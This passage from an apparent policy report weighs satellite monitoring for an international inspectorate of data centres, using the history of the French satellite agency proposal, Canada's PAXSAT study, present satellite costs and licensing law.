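The rule works best if the state that withholds the images also hosts the site. If the United States withheld images of a Chinese data centre, the rule would send inspectors to China because of an American decision. The United States might even withhold images deliberately to trigger an inspection. China would be unlikely to sign such an agreement.

The agreement could instead allow an inspection only if the host had imposed or requested the restriction. That would cover a site in Texas, but it would cover a site in Abu Dhabi only if somebody could prove that the Emirati government had asked Washington to restrict the images. In other cases, the agreement could require the state that withheld the images to give the inspectorate a substitute, such as a picture from its own spy satellites. The inspectorate would then be relying on a government's images again, which the accused state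 could easily dismiss.

The rule adds little expense while imagery keeps arriving, since inspectors travel only after an interruption. But the host government can break the agreement and refuse the visit, as Iran did at Isfahan, and war may make travel unsafe. Other member states would still learn something from a refusal that they would not learn from an unexplained gap in the images.

### The French proposal for a satellite agency

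If an inspectorate had its own satellites, nobody could buy up its images or put another customer first. On 25 May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the UN General Assembly. At the time, only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites good enough to check arms agreements, and Giscard d'Estaing wanted disarmament to take place "under the control of all" (quoted in Dupuy, *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*).

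A memorandum from the French Government set out three stages for the agency. It would start with a centre to process images from states that had satellites, then build receiving stations linked directly to those satellites, and finally acquire satellites of its own. The agency would be part of the UN system, funded by compulsory and voluntary contributions and by fees for its services.

In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 for a study of the idea, with both superpowers among the 18 abstentions. In their preliminary conclusions, published in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), the experts thought the agency would need images with a resolution of 3 to 5 metres to find large weapons and facilities, and about half a metre to describe most types of weapon. Only a few governments had half-metre images then,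 but anyone can now order one through a reseller for a few hundred dollars.

Dorn gives the cost estimates from the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). The experts considered these estimates approximate because nobody had designed the system yet.

| Phase | What the agency would have | Estimated cost, 1980 prices |
|---|---|---|
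| 1 | A centre to interpret other states' images | $8 million to set up, then $25–30 million a year, plus any images it had to buy |
| 2 | Ten receiving stations | $60–80 million to build |
| 3 | Three satellites | About $1 billion |

A satellite that could change its orbit to look closely at one place would cost about $1.5 billion over ten years, including research and ground facilities. The experts pointed out that even the most expensive phase would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual arms spending.

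### Why the agency never came into being

The United States told the UN that the agency would be "neither feasible nor desirable". According to Dorn's summary, it objected that member states would struggle to agree on how to make decisions and who could see the data, that analysts might need secret information from other sources to interpret the pictures, and that the cost would be prohibitive. The United States also thought the parties to an agreement could verify it better themselves.

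Some of these were serious problems, but in 1985 Stansfield Turner, who was director of the CIA in 1978, gave a simpler reason for the US position: "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather." Turner had supported that position but now wrote that it had been a mistake. By then several other countries had satellites or were developing them, and he thought the United States could share its older satellite technology without risk.

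The Soviet Union abstained at first and then opposed the plan, objecting that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. In December 1982 the General Assembly voted 126 to 9 to ask how the agency might be set up in practice, with the Soviet Union voting against and the United States abstaining. In October 1983 the Secretary-General reported that the Assembly would have to decide on a process and a legal framework. No state took that step, and the Assembly did not formally consider the proposal again in the following years.

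Cost doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Governments did not fund even the first phase, which needed only $8 million to set up. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian official, blamed the expense of satellites, but also the superpowers' lack of cooperation and the question of who should receive the data. The superpowers' cooperation mattered because the agency would have relied on other states' images for its first two phases. Countries that disliked the plan could have stopped it from working by withholding theirs.

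Another weakness of the French design was its consent rule. According to the French Government memorandum, a state could ask for an investigation of another state, but the agency would then need the consent of the state being investigated. The Security Council could also order an investigation, but the superpowers could veto that. If an inspectorate adopted the same rule for its own satellites, a state could keep it from photographing the most important sites by refusing consent.

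A 1993 United Nations report shows how the positions later changed. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an International Space Monitoring Agency, with a processing centre and then a network of receiving stations, much like the plan it had voted against. France now wanted only a small agency to process images from civilian satellites, and stressed that this was not the beginning of a universal verification system. In 1994 Hashimoto's *Verification Systems from Outer Space* called for reviving the original idea, using both civilian and military satellites. By then the IAEA could buy images from SPOT, and governments had less reason to build a new agency.

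### Canada's PAXSAT study

Canada investigated whether countries other than the superpowers could build such satellites. Its foreign ministry hired Spar Aerospace to study two designs. PAXSAT A would look at other satellites to see whether they carried weapons. PAXSAT B would watch tanks and troops in Europe and is the closer model for an inspectorate. Spar finished studying PAXSAT B in the autumn of 1986.

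According to the United Nations, PAXSAT B had to be able to photograph any point in the region within 36 hours, in case a state suddenly broke the agreement, and to survey the whole region every 30 to 40 days. It needed radar because Europe is so cloudy. The study found that two radar satellites at 800 km could reach any site every 36 hours, while two optical satellites at 300 km could do so every three and a half days. According to Dorn, it concluded that countries other than the superpowers had the technology to build the system by the mid to late 1990s, but Canada never built it.

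### What satellites cost now

Small satellites have made the last phase of the French plan far cheaper. The three satellites in the UN study would cost about $4 billion in today's money. In January 2025 Planet announced a $230 million deal to supply ten of its high-resolution Pelican satellites to the Japanese company SKY Perfect JSAT, or about $23 million each.

Four satellites, the number in PAXSAT B, would cost $92 million at Planet's price. If they lasted five years, that would be about $18 million a year, before the cost of a control centre and staff. The monthly images of 200 sites would cost $720,000 a year, so the satellites would be about 25 times as expensive. They would also photograph each site much less often than the large commercial fleets can.

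Replacing its suppliers with its own satellites would therefore make little sense for an inspectorate. A few satellites would be more useful in reserve, to check the most important sites when companies stopped selling images. Radar satellites would be better for this than optical ones, because cloud could spoil the few optical images the inspectorate could take. A state that knew about the reserve would also gain less from asking operators to withhold their images.

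### Who would license the inspectorate's satellites

The US licensing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations exempts only US government agencies. As worded, it would require a UN body that chose its targets from an office in New York to get a US licence, unless the UN's legal immunities protected it. The rule would not apply to an inspectorate that chose its targets from Vienna.

If the inspectorate hired a US company to run its satellites, the contract would have to give the inspectorate the final say over every image, because a company that could refuse an order would probably count as the operator and need a licence. The inspectorate could also buy satellites from a US company and run them from abroad, but the Commerce Department would first have to approve the transfer.

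Other countries have similar laws. An inspectorate could look for a host country with few data centres and little interest in hiding anyone else's, but it would then depend on that country's government staying friendly.

An inspectorate that states set up by treaty might not need a national licence to operate its own satellites. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes both an international organisation and those of its members that have joined the Outer Space Treaty responsible for the organisation's activities in space. The European Space Agency, which also belongs to its member states, already has its own satellites. The inspectorate would still need a country to launch from and a government to register its radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union. A hostile state could try to use either requirement to delay the satellites, but would have much less influence over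 them after launch.

A government could still jam the signals of an inspectorate's own satellites or try to blind their cameras. The promise in the ABM Treaty was meant to rule out this kind of interference, so it would suit those satellites much better than it would suit purchases of imagery. Member states would only have to extend the promise from one another's satellites to the inspectorate's.
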